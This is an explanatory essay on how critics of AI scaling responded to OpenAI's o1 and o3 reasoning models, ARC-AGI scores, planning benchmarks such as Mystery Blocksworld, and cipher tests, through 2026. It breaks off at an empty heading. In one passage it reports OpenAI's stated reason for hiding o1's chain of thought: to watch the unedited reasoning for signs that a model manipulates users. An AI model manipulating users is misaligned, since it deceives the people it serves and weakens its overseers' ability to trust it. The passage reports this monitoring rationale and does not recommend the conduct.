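# How critics of AI scaling responded to reasoning models and the ARC-AGI results, from o1 to late 2026

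## What the critics had argued and what the ARC puzzles measure

Scaling means improving AI models by giving them more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), more training data and more computing power. Between 2020 and 2024, scaling improved large language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, the model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT in mid-2024. Companies planned their spending around scaling laws, which describe how performance rises with the computing power used for training. Scaling critics accepted that performance rises this way, but they rejected the conclusion many people drew, that scaling language models would by itself produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the breadth and adaptability of a human mind.

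In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Much of the argument over these models concerned one test, ARC-AGI, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles that the computer scientist François Chollet published in 2019. People find most of the puzzles easy, but for years language models failed nearly all of them. By September 2026 the first version of the test was close to saturated, according to *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether models can reuse the rules they infer. Whether the critics responded honestly to that change depends on what they had committed themselves to beforehand.

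### The critics in mid-2024

Chollet gave the fullest statement of the case in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (June 2024). He called a language model an "interpolative memory", a huge store of patterns and small programs from the training data. He said the model can blend what it has stored but cannot go far beyond it. His example was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said models could handle a shift of three or five, because the internet is full of examples with those numbers, but failed at nine, although the procedure is the same. On this view, a bigger model holds more programs and is more useful, but is no better at making new ones.

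Patel countered with Google's Gemini 1.5, which could translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers after reading a dictionary and a grammar book in its prompt. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its training data. That reply is flawed because it is hard to refute. Nobody can search the training data well enough to check it, and almost any success can be explained as retrieval. Chollet's better argument was ARC, whose puzzles he had tried to make novel.

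Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best known of the critics, wrote in Fortune (2025) that scaling laws, like Moore's law for computer chips, are only observations and might stop holding. He had predicted in a 2022 essay that progress would hit a wall. In *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, Marcus (2024) pointed to the modest gains from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo and wrote that the wall "may finally be approaching". As a remedy, he wanted researchers to explore combining language models with classical AI, which he compared in an interview with Communications of the ACM to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's two systems of thought. He likened language models to System One, which is fast and reflexive, and classical AI to System Two, which reasons deliberately.

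Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had publicly mocked Marcus's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall. By mid-2024 he was also criticizing scaling, but for a different reason. He argued that a system that learns only from text has no working model of the physical world and cannot plan in it. He was advising students who wanted to build the next generation of AI not to work on language models.

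Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, argued that language models retrieve approximate answers and can neither plan reliably nor check their own plans. His main evidence came from block-stacking problems, where GPT-4's success rate collapsed when he disguised the names of the objects and actions without changing the logic. He proposed using the models to guess solutions and a separate, sound program to verify them.

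Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued that a system can solve one puzzle about "inside" and "outside" without having the concept. She and her colleagues had built ConceptARC, a set of puzzles that vary a single concept, to test for this. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Mitchell (2024) gave the example of a neural network that had mastered the video game Breakout but played much worse after researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels.

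Chollet said he had argued for years that scaling up deep learning would keep producing gains but would not lead to AGI. He thought the missing part was program search, which means looking through many candidate procedures for one that fits the given examples, with a neural network suggesting where to look.

Chollet and Marcus expected that solving new puzzles would require explicit symbolic machinery, so a model that solved them just by writing text would count heavily against their view. It would count much less against LeCun's. Mitchell would first want to see how the model did on variations of the puzzles.

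### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The definition corrects for three quantities. Priors are what the system has built in, experience is the practice it gets, and generalisation difficulty is how far the test situations depart from the practised ones. In simplified form, each task on which the system reaches the required level of skill contributes

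generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is a weighted average of these contributions. Chollet expressed the quantities in algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Nobody can compute that length in general, so the formula is a guide to designing tests and does not itself yield scores.

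Chollet divides by priors and experience because developers can otherwise use unlimited training data or hand-coded knowledge to reach any level of skill at a given task, and the result reveals little about the next task. He used this to answer an old complaint, made by the historian Pamela McCorduck, that critics say "that's not thinking" each time a machine succeeds. People take good chess as a sign of intelligence because every strong human player had to learn the game. That inference fails for a program whose designers supplied the skill. Chollet published this argument when GPT-2 was new, so he did not invent it to explain away language models.

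He also listed efficiency in computation, time and energy as possible additions to the definition, but left them out because he thought efficient use of information was the more useful target. The 2019 formula therefore does not penalise a system that needs few examples but uses a lot of computing power.

Chollet wanted people and machines to start from the same prior knowledge so that they could be compared fairly. He based it on the theory of core knowledge in developmental psychology, which holds that humans have four innate systems: objects and elementary physics, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. Solving an ARC puzzle should therefore require no language, learned symbols such as arrows, or facts about the world.

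### ARC-AGI-1

Chollet made 1,000 tasks by hand. Each has a few demonstrations, 3.3 on average, that pair an input grid with an output grid. Grids run from 1×1 to 30×30 cells in up to ten colours. The solver then gets a new input grid and must build the whole output grid, including working out its height and width. An attempt fails if any cell is wrong. The original rules allowed three attempts per test grid, and the later competitions allowed two. The score is the share of tasks solved.

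The tasks now fall into four sets.

| Set | Tasks | Who sees them |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | Anyone; these are the easiest |
| Public evaluation | 400 | Anyone |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100 | Unpublished, but commercial models receive them through their interfaces |
| Private evaluation | 100 | Nobody outside the competition servers |

Scores on different ARC task sets are not directly comparable. The public tasks are on GitHub, a code-sharing site whose contents go into training data. Chollet created the private tasks after the others, and they seem to be harder. The commonly cited human score of 85 percent comes from paid online workers who did part of the easy training set, so the human average on the other sets was unknown in 2024.

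One of Chollet's sample tasks has a red object that moves towards a blue one until they touch. A small puzzle on that rule looks like this, with R for red, B for blue and dots for black:

```
Demonstration 1
. . . . . . .        . . . . . . .
R . . . . B .   ->   . . . . R B .
. . . . . . .        . . . . . . .

Demonstration 2
. R .        . . .
. . .   ->   . . .
. . .        . R .
. B .        . B .

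Test input
. . . . . . .
. B . . . R R
. . . . . . .
```

The first demonstration fits several rules: red moves four cells, moves right, or moves until it meets blue. In the second, red moves down two cells, so only the last rule fits both. In the test, the red shape is two cells wide, unlike in either demonstration, and lies to the right of the blue cell. A person assumes without thinking that the two red cells are one object and move together, so the answer is a grid of the same size whose middle row reads dot, B, R, R, dot, dot, dot. A program that learned "put one red cell beside the blue one" would fit both demonstrations but fail the test.

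### How a reasoning model works

Patel gave Chollet a school math problem that helps explain the three techniques behind reasoning models. In a class of 30 students, one-fifth are 12 years old, one-third are 13 and one-tenth are 11. How many are another age?

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model generates before its answer. Here it might read, "6 are twelve, 10 are thirteen, 3 are eleven, that makes 19, and 30 minus 19 is 11." Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next one, so it never has to produce the final number in one step.

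Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains models on such problems. The model writes many chains for the same question, a simple program compares each final number with 11, and training adjusts the parameters to make chains like the successful ones more probable. The method suits mathematics and programming because answers in those fields are easy to check. The program doesn't check the steps, so a chain that reaches 11 through two errors that cancel out earns the same reward as a sound one.

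Test-time compute is the computing power a system uses while answering, rather than during training. Mitchell contrasts a network that reads handwritten characters, which needs a lot of computation in training and almost none to read each character, with Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue had no training and did an enormous amount of searching before every move. A language model can use more test-time compute by writing a longer chain of reasoning, or by answering the question 100 times and taking a majority vote, which submits the most frequent answer. If 40 of the 100 chains reach the correct answer, 11, and the rest scatter across different wrong answers, the vote selects 11, even though any single chain was more likely to be wrong than right.

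Chollet was unimpressed by success on school problems of this kind, on which models already scored about 95 percent. He said people use "reasoning" to mean two different things. One is recognising the type of problem, fetching a stored template and filling in the numbers. The other is assembling a new procedure from known pieces for a problem that fits no template. A model could produce a correct chain of thought about the 30 students either way.

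### What Chollet predicted

The interview coincided with the launch of ARC Prize, a competition that Chollet ran with Mike Knoop, co-founder of the software company Zapier. The prize pool was more than a million dollars. Knoop expected AI systems to take years to solve the puzzles.

Patel asked twice what it would mean if a model reached 80 percent within a year. Chollet was first "pretty skeptical" that it would happen, and said that if it did, one would have to look at how, because training on millions of similar puzzles would still be memorisation. When Patel asked again whether such a score would put the field on track for AGI, Chollet answered "Quite possibly, yes", provided the model had not trained on material that tries to anticipate the test. He accepted some training on ARC-like puzzles to convey core knowledge, but not on tens of millions of them. He did not say how much training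 between those extremes would be acceptable, which became a problem six months later when OpenAI's o3-preview passed 80 percent.

To change his mind, he wanted a "critical mass of cases" in which a model adapts on the spot to a task that is new relative to its training data. This general condition did not mention ARC, and he said it would apply to any AI technique.

Patel said his more optimistic friends agreed that scaling was not enough. They expected developers to add reinforcement learning that encourages a model to continue along lines of reasoning that end up correct, and they thought this was fairly straightforward and would arrive within a couple of years. This exchange bears most directly on o1, because the friends came close to describing the reasoning models OpenAI began to release three months later. Chollet said that whether they were right was an empirical question, but his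 intuition was that deliberate reasoning was "the very hard and unobvious part" and that scaling the memory was the easy part.

He also predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years. He expected the winning ARC system to combine deep learning with program search. He said that letting a language model write and run code would be legitimate, but that generating so many practice puzzles that some inevitably overlapped with the test would be cheating.

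### Greenblatt's 8,000 programs

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried the code-writing approach the same month. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) describes his procedure, which took him about six days to build. He gave GPT-4o each puzzle as an image and in several text forms, along with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, and had it write about 5,000 Python programs that might implement the puzzle's rule. He ran the programs on the demonstrations, picked the 12 most promising, showed GPT-4o their outputs, and collected about 3,000 attempted repairs. He then chose the answer by a vote among the programs that reproduced every demonstration.

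The method solved 50 percent of 100 public evaluation tasks with three guesses, and 48 percent with two. Without the repairs, it solved 37 percent. Each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 percentage points, and Greenblatt estimated that reaching 70 percent would take about two million programs per puzzle.

He first presented this as a record, over a previous best of 34 percent. Readers pointed out that the 34 percent came from the private set, and that the same older system scored about 52 percent on the public set. A run on semi-private tasks largely supported his claim. ARC Prize reported that he scored 43 percent on those tasks with 2,048 programs per task, the top score on the leaderboard open to commercial models.

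Greenblatt thought Chollet now had to concede one of three things: that a score of 50 percent requires no learning during the test, that picking the best of several thousand programs is a kind of learning, or that language models learn something from the examples in a prompt. He favored the third, reasoning that random Python programs would essentially never solve an ARC task, so GPT-4o must have been getting close to the right rule from the demonstrations alone.

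Chollet replied that a language model plus a code interpreter is neurosymbolic, since it combines a neural network with explicit symbols and rules, and that generating and checking programs is the program search he had been recommending. The interview shows that he already held this position. Greenblatt answered that if any use of Python makes a system neurosymbolic, the claim that AI needs neurosymbolic methods is not very interesting. One reader said that even under that broad definition, the claim would be refuted if a language model scored high by taking the puzzles as prompts and returning the finished grids.

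The argument on Redwood Research's blog was about brute force. One sceptic said that needing 5,000 programs per puzzle looked more like luck than reasoning, but that he would reconsider if fewer than 500 were enough. Greenblatt reported a score of 26 percent with 128 programs, and later 36 percent with about 256 in an improved version. The sceptic changed his view slightly in response.

Chollet had told Patel that models which could synthesise new programs, "however simple", ought to be able to do ARC. GPT-4o evidently could do about half the public tasks, if it had thousands of tries and something else picked out the correct one. That seems to rule out the strongest version of the memory theory, in which models only retrieve what they have memorised. A weaker version remains possible, in which models rarely assemble new procedures and cannot tell when they have succeeded. This version fits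 well with Kambhampati's division of labour between guessing and verifying. Greenblatt expected scale to solve ARC as it had solved other benchmarks, and doubted that the test tracked anything important, because a few days of engineering could raise the score so much.

### The standings in 2024

Progress before that year had been slow. The first ARC competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20 percent of the private tasks by searching by brute force through programs built from hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's report on the third version of the test. GPT-3, then new, scored zero on the public tasks. By June 2024 the record was about 34 percent. Jack Cole's team held it with a language model of only 240 million parameters, which they trained on millions of generated puzzles and then trained further on each test puzzle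 as it came up. Without that last step, Chollet told Patel, such a model got 1 or 2 percent.

The 2024 competition used the private set, with no internet access, a 12-hour limit and a grand prize for reaching 85 percent. It drew 1,430 teams, and the leaders mostly extended Cole's approach. They generated extra training puzzles to fine-tune a language model, then generated extra demonstrations from each test puzzle's own to fine-tune it again (test-time training). Finally, they produced many candidate answers and chose among them by voting or similar methods. Mitchell was surprised that this worked so well and a bit disappointed. She had liked ARC because a solver was supposed to need little training on the domain, a handful of demonstrations and modest computing power, and the winning systems had got around these limits.

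The winning entry scored 53.5 percent. Another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5 percent but could not win a prize because it did not publish its code. GPT-4o solved about 5 percent of the same kind of puzzle when asked directly for the answer.

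## The release of o1 in September 2024

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, three months after Chollet's interview with Patel. That day it released o1-preview, an early version, and o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper one. The full o1 followed on 5 December. Most of the headline results in the announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), came from the full model, so until December outsiders were testing something weaker. On AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematics students in the United States, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems with one attempt at each. o1-preview solved 45 percent and GPT-4o 9 percent.

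### What OpenAI disclosed and withheld

Two graphs in the announcement mattered most for the scaling debate. One plots o1's accuracy on AIME against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against test-time compute. In both, accuracy climbs fairly steadily along a logarithmic compute axis, so each doubling of compute adds roughly the same number of points. Marcus had been arguing that the returns from bigger models were shrinking. OpenAI now had two other things to scale, and it wrote that their limits differ substantially from those of pre-training, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict text. A critic could read the same graphs less favorably, since each further gain of the same size takes about twice as much compute as the one before.

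OpenAI also showed that o1 scored higher with more attempts. A majority vote over 64 answers raised its AIME score from 74 to 83 percent, and choosing among 1,000 answers with a trained scoring function raised it to 93 percent. A version with further training in programming attempted the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem, the limit for human contestants, and 362 points, enough for a gold medal, with 10,000 submissions per problem.

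OpenAI did not publish o1's size, its training data or the amount of compute behind each score, and it hid the chain of thought. The company said it wanted to be able to monitor an unedited chain for signs that a model was manipulating users, but did not want to show users text it had not trained to follow its policies. It also cited competitive advantage. Users saw a summary written by the model, and developers paid for the hidden text. The developer Simon Willison called this a big step backwards, according to The Decoder's *Users share initial reactions to OpenAI's new "o1" AI model*. The secrecy meant that critics, like everyone else outside the company, could not examine o1's reasoning to check whether it was new or came from the training data.

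Marcus complained about the missing details too. In a post on X that The Decoder quoted, he called the model impressive but thought it "HIGHLY speculative" that a system that does well in seconds would do amazing things if given a month. His doubt was fair, because OpenAI's graphs covered one mathematics exam and nothing close to a month. In his newsletter, Marcus made the more useful point that o1 seemed to depend heavily on synthetic data, which is easier to produce in some fields, such as parts of mathematics, than in others. If so, the gains should be uneven, and OpenAI's own figures fit that. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics and coding, but not on some language tasks. Marcus also noted with some pleasure that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called o1 "still flawed, still limited".

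The mathematician Terence Tao found that o1 could reach a correct solution with a lot of hints but did not produce the key ideas itself (quoted in Willison, 2024). He compared working with it to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", and thought earlier models had been closer to an incompetent one. OpenAI's exam results had little bearing on LeCun's main complaint, which concerned the physical world.

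### The ARC Prize test

ARC Prize had results within a day. It gave o1 the same plain prompt it used for other models, with no added search or voting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists these scores:

| Model | Average minutes per task | Semi-private tasks | Public tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 4.2 | 18% | 21.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 14% | 21% |
| o1-mini | 3.0 | 9.5% | 12.8% |
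| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 5% | 9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 1.1 | 4.5% | 8% |

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary language model, matched o1-preview on the public tasks and solved about four fewer puzzles on the semi-private ones, while taking less than a tenth of the time. (ARC Prize's total running times for the 400 public tasks, 70 hours for o1-preview and 30 minutes for Claude, imply a much bigger gap than its average times do.) o1-preview's semi-private score was more than three times GPT-4o's. If outsiders were right in guessing that OpenAI had built o1 on a version of GPT-4o, that gain came from the new training. The full o1 later reached 32 percent on the semi-private tasks, still far short of the 53.6 percent scored by the best system built for the puzzles on ARC Prize's 2024 leaderboard.

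ARC Prize conceded that a model that writes out intermediate steps can combine pieces of several programs and so adapt to a new task, whereas a model that answers in one pass can only reapply a program it has memorised. But it held that o1 had moved only from "memorize the answers" to "memorize the reasoning". It argued that OpenAI had added a great many generated chains of thought to the training data, and that o1 did well on problems that resembled them. ARC Prize expected such models to keep struggling with problems that need new reasoning, which it said was why o1 was so much better at olympiad problems than at ARC-AGI's coloured grids.

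These two claims are in tension. In June Chollet had said that assembling a new procedure from known pieces was the kind of reasoning that counted, and ARC Prize was now saying that o1 could do some of it. The claim that a model has memorised its reasoning is also about as hard to refute as the claim that it has memorised its answers, at least while the chains of thought stay secret. But the prediction about novel puzzles could be tested, and OpenAI tested it again in December.

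ARC Prize also noted that OpenAI's test-time curve had the same shape as Greenblatt's for GPT-4o. Brute-force search gives similar curves, and ARC Prize estimated that beating the test that way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle. Greenblatt's rate of about 3 points per doubling gives a roughly similar figure of 34 million, since going from 43 to 85 percent takes 14 doublings of his 2,048 programs. This is a good argument against simply drawing more samples from the same model, but a weaker one against reasoning models, because better training could raise the starting score or increase the gain from each doubling.

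### Ciphers and likely answers

R. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, looked for traces of memorisation in a different way. He and colleagues had argued in 2023 that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where that should make no difference. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of their tests on o1-preview. One was decoding a shift cipher, Chollet's example from June. The same mechanical procedure works whether the hidden message is a normal sentence or an odd string of words. Yet o1-preview decoded 92 percent of the most probable messages and 47 percent of the least probable. It also tended to write longer hidden chains of thought for the improbable ones. The researchers found the same pattern when it decoded Pig Latin, reversed lists of words and swapped words.

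They also compared common tasks with rare variants. o1-preview did almost as well on the rare variants as on the common tasks. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 percent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 percent. Earlier models had done much worse on at least some of the rare variants. When the tasks were harder, a gap reappeared. o1-preview sorted words that all began with "i" better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It handled a cipher shift of 12, which is rare in training data, about as well as the common shift of 13 when the message was likely, but worse when the message was unlikely.

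So Chollet's cipher example no longer worked in the simple form he had given Patel. A model that decodes nearly half of the most improbable messages cannot have stored the answers, so it is following some procedure. It also seems to drift towards plausible text as it decodes. People might well make the same kind of error, but McCoy and colleagues did not test human participants.

### Blocksworld and its disguises

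Kambhampati's group had built *PlanBench* in 2022 to test whether a model is planning or retrieving what it knows about the world, which is hard to tell from everyday planning questions. Its main puzzle is Blocksworld, an old exercise in AI research in which one hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand can hold one block at a time and can only pick up a block with nothing on top of it. The solver has to list the moves that turn the starting arrangement into the goal.

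Suppose block B is on block C, and the goal is to have C on B. The plan is to unstack B from C, put B down, pick up C and stack it on B. In the disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, the researchers keep the rules and change the words:

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| pick up a block from the table | attack an object |
| unstack a block from another | feast an object from another |
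| put a block down on the table | succumb an object |
| stack a block on another | overcome an object from another |
| B is on C | B craves C |
| the hand is empty | harmony |

In the second version, B craves C, the goal is that C craves B, and the answer is to feast B from C, succumb B, attack C and overcome C from B. The prompt states when each action is allowed and what it changes, which is all the information needed to solve the problem. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, treats the words as arbitrary symbols and solves both versions perfectly. A model that relies on the many texts about stacking blocks in its training data can no longer do so in the second version.

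A lower score on the disguised version doesn't prove that a model only memorises, because "attack" and "feast" have misleading meanings that would slow most people down too. But GPT-4 still solved only 10 percent when the researchers gave it the full dictionary for turning the puzzle back into blocks. That result is harder to explain by the misleading words, because language models are good at translation.

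About a week after o1's release, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) reported on it in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* ("LRM" stands for "large reasoning model"). In case the disguised puzzles had leaked into o1's training data, they added a third version that used random strings of letters and digits as names.

| Test | Best earlier model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 3 to 5 blocks | 62.6% | 97.8% |
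| Disguised | under 5% | 52.8% |
| Random strings | 0% | 37.3% |
| Longer, 6 to 20 blocks | not given | 23.6% |
| Unsolvable, correctly recognised | about 0% | 27% |

The longer problems needed at least 20 moves, and most of o1-preview's successes were on those that needed fewer than 28. The researchers noticed that the hidden reasoning stopped getting longer as the problems got harder. They suspected that OpenAI had capped its length, which would have lowered the score.

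On the unsolvable problems, o1-preview gave a complete and necessarily wrong plan 54 percent of the time, and in most of the other failures it returned an empty plan. It sometimes gave justifications for its mistakes, in one case that block A counted as being on C because A was on B and B was on C. With random strings, it labeled 11.5 percent of the solvable problems impossible. Earlier models had rarely made this error because they rarely labeled any problem impossible.

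o1-preview also cost much more than GPT-4o, at $42.12 per hundred problems compared with $0.65, and the group spent nearly $1,900 in under a week. Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer, and its answers were guaranteed to be correct. The longer journal version, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), showed in a case study that other ways of using test-time compute could do just as well for the same money.

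Kambhampati and his co-authors now called o1 a "quantum improvement" and wrote that it seemed to be an approximate reasoner, whereas its predecessors had been approximate retrievers. They still judged the gains neither general nor robust. This was a real concession, because the disguised puzzles were their own test and no model had come close to passing it before. But by putting o1 in a new category, they could keep their original claim, restated in the paper's title, that language models can't plan. The results for ordinary models support that distinction, but it does little to support doubts that AI companies can achieve planning through scaling, since the companies could scale the new kind of model instead.

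### The same planning tests in 2025 and 2026

The 2024 scores are now out of date, though the improvement was uneven at first. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. On the leaderboard in the PlanBench group's code collection, *LLMs and Planning*, R1 solved 53.6 percent of the longer problems, more than twice o1-preview's share. It did worse than o1-preview on the disguised problems (43.3 percent) and the random strings (25.8 percent).

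*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) provides the clearest later evidence. The researchers tested models without tools on 360 new tasks in eight domains, and a separate program checked every plan. The tasks were far harder than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in the Blocksworld problems. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, while the best conventional planner solved 234 with 30 minutes per task. When the researchers replaced all the names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, but GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152 and R1 from 157 to 93. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 20 to zero.

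Memorisation explains little of Gemini's result. Its chain of thought shows that it often recognised Blocksworld and three other domains from their structure, even with random names, so earlier exposure may have helped it there. But it never recognised the other four, where it lost only seven tasks in total. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) adds that Gemini 3 Pro usually finds plans close to the shortest possible, but does worse when the same kind of problem is presented as an unfamiliar puzzle about graphs.

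Not every recent model does this well. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured scores on Mystery Blocksworld of 97 percent for Gemini 3 Flash but only 33 percent for GPT-5.4. They graded the results with another language model rather than a plan checker, so these figures are less certain.

Kambhampati's objection about cost has held up better than his objection about ability. Corrêa and colleagues note that conventional planners run on a single processor core and often finish in seconds, while language models need clusters of specialised chips and orders of magnitude more energy. A language model also still can't guarantee a correct plan without an outside checker. Unsolvable problems have had less attention. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against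 Formal Semantics*, found that the systems they tested recognised an impossible task less than 10 percent of the time. Their four models included the lightweight Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

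## The o3 announcement of December 2024 and the first responses

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, three months after o1-preview. Almost nobody outside the company could use it, but OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for access. Willison (2024) noted in *Live blog* that OpenAI titled the livestream "Early evals for OpenAI o3". OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025, so the December model is known as o3-preview.

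### The scores

Most of the stream was about mathematics and programming. o3-preview solved 96.7 percent of the AIME problems and about 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that can take specialists hours or days. No earlier model had solved more than 2 percent of FrontierMath. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, the research group that created FrontierMath, had expected models to reach 25 percent at the end of 2025, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's roundup *o3, Oh My*.

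Then Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, presented the results on ARC-AGI-1, which his organisation had verified.

| Task set | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Public evaluation (400 tasks) | 82.8% | 91.5% |

Both settings took a majority vote over repeated attempts, and the high setting used about 172 times as much computing power as the low one. Only the low setting stayed within the spending limit for ARC Prize's public leaderboard. Neither could win the $600,000 grand prize, because entries had to run offline on the private tasks.

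Greenblatt had needed six days of engineering to get GPT-4o to about 50 percent on public tasks. OpenAI essentially prompted o3-preview to find the common rule that turns an input grid into an output grid. Kamradt's first thought when he saw the prompt was "That's it?" Brandon McKinzie of OpenAI said he had written down a format that looked clean, and that there was nothing more to it.

ARC Prize considers a result overfitted if its scores on the public and semi-private puzzles differ by more than 10 points, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025). o3-preview also passes this check, with a gap of 7 points at low compute and 4 at high. A system from MIT that came second on the 2024 leaderboard has a gap of 15. The check can't detect practice on similar puzzles, which would raise both scores.

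In September, ARC Prize had expected reasoning models to keep struggling with problems that need new reasoning. The full o1 had reached 32 percent on the semi-private tasks. If the puzzles are as novel as ARC Prize says, its prediction proved wrong after about three months.

o3-preview scored above 85 percent, the average for paid online workers on easier puzzles. It did not beat the top human result, although Willison understood Kamradt to say that it had. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97 and 98 percent.

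### Chollet's concession

Chollet had seen the results in advance and published his response the same day. In their report on the 2024 competition, which describes the situation as of 5 December, he and his colleagues had still taken the fact that the test remained unbeaten as "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist".

Chollet now called o3 "a genuine breakthrough, marking a qualitative shift in AI capabilities", in a passage that Mitchell quoted in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* He said it could adapt to tasks it had never encountered and was arguably approaching human-level performance on ARC. In another passage, which Willison (2024) reposted, he noted that language models had taken four years to get from 0 to 5 percent on ARC, and wrote that "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3."

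This was a concession, because he was now crediting o3 with the kind of adaptation that he had told Patel in June would change his mind. He did not dismiss the score as the product of practice, even though OpenAI had disclosed that o3-preview trained on some of the public ARC tasks.

He still denied that o3 was AGI. It failed some very easy puzzles, and early data suggested that it might score under 30 percent on the next version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, on which he thought a smart person would score over 95 percent. His position was mostly consistent with what he had said in the June interview, before o3 was announced. He had said then that a legitimate solution to ARC would probably be "a huge milestone on the way to AGI" without necessarily being AGI, and that a second version was coming. Work on that version had begun in 2022.

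Chollet's account of what kind of system o3 was is more doubtful. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) excerpts the essay in which he conjectured that o3 searches through possible chains of thought while a second model judges them. He called this "deep learning-guided program search". On that reading, the June forecast had come true, since the hybrid he had recommended, not a plain language model, had solved ARC.

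This was arguably consistent with what he had said in June. He had described a search over programs in which one neural network suggests the next step and another judges whether to backtrack, and had said that something like this "would solve ARC". His December description of o3 has the same parts. Others also thought that o3 was more than a language model. Willison doubted that it still qualified as one, and Mitchell called it a system that incorporates one.

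But in June Chollet had also said that going beyond local generalisation meant moving "to a different type of model", built from discrete logical operators, with program search as its outer structure. A chain of thought in ordinary English is very different from that. He had also used the term "program synthesis" loosely. He had told Patel that Jack Cole's method of training a model further on each test puzzle was "effectively a form of program synthesis", and he later said much the same of Greenblatt's Python programs. A term broad enough to cover both of those methods and o3's chain of thought would probably cover any method that solved the test.

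Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, described the models much more plainly. He wrote that o1 was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 came from scaling up that training. Patel's optimistic friends had predicted something close to this in June, and Chollet had replied that deliberate reasoning was the hard and unobvious part.

So the classification looks like an after-the-fact fix, though Chollet based it on ideas he already held. It let him keep the claim that language models can't solve ARC despite o3's score of 87.5 percent, but it depended on a guess about how o3 worked that outsiders couldn't check. He could have defended a narrower claim without guessing. GPT-4o, the product of years of scaling up pre-training, scored 5 percent, so something besides pre-training made the difference. If McAleese was right, Chollet's mistake in June was misjudging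 how hard it would be to add.

### Mitchell's three assumptions

Mitchell found o3's performance "quite amazing" but was less sure what it measured. ARC had appealed to her because of three assumptions from Chollet's 2019 paper: little training on such puzzles, few demonstrations and modest computing power.

In her view, the winners of the 2024 competition had already broken all three by generating puzzles, multiplying the demonstrations and producing many candidate answers. She called this "the bitter lesson of ARC", after an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods using lots of data and computation beat attempts to build human knowledge into a system.

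o3-preview comes out of this comparison better than the prize winners. As far as Mitchell could tell, it used neither generated puzzles nor multiplied demonstrations, though it had practised on some ARC tasks. What it clearly broke was the assumption about computing power. That is the weakest of the three as an objection to the result, because Chollet had left computation out of his formula for intelligence. She had first complained on social media of "brute-force compute", but withdrew the phrase in her essay. The model generates its chains of thought intelligently, she wrote, so "heuristic search" was a better description.

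She was most interested in whether o3 had learned the concepts in the puzzles. She wanted to see it tested on variations of the same task, on other tasks that use the same concept, and on the same concept outside ARC. Nobody had run these tests in December, and the four scores can't show whether o3 had learned the concepts.

She also wanted a bigger private test, because 100 tasks are too few for strong conclusions. A score of 87.5 percent on 100 tasks has a margin of error of six or seven points either way, by a standard calculation. That margin hardly affects the comparison with o1's 32 percent, but it means o3-preview's lead over the 85 percent human mark could be luck.

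### Marcus and the presentation

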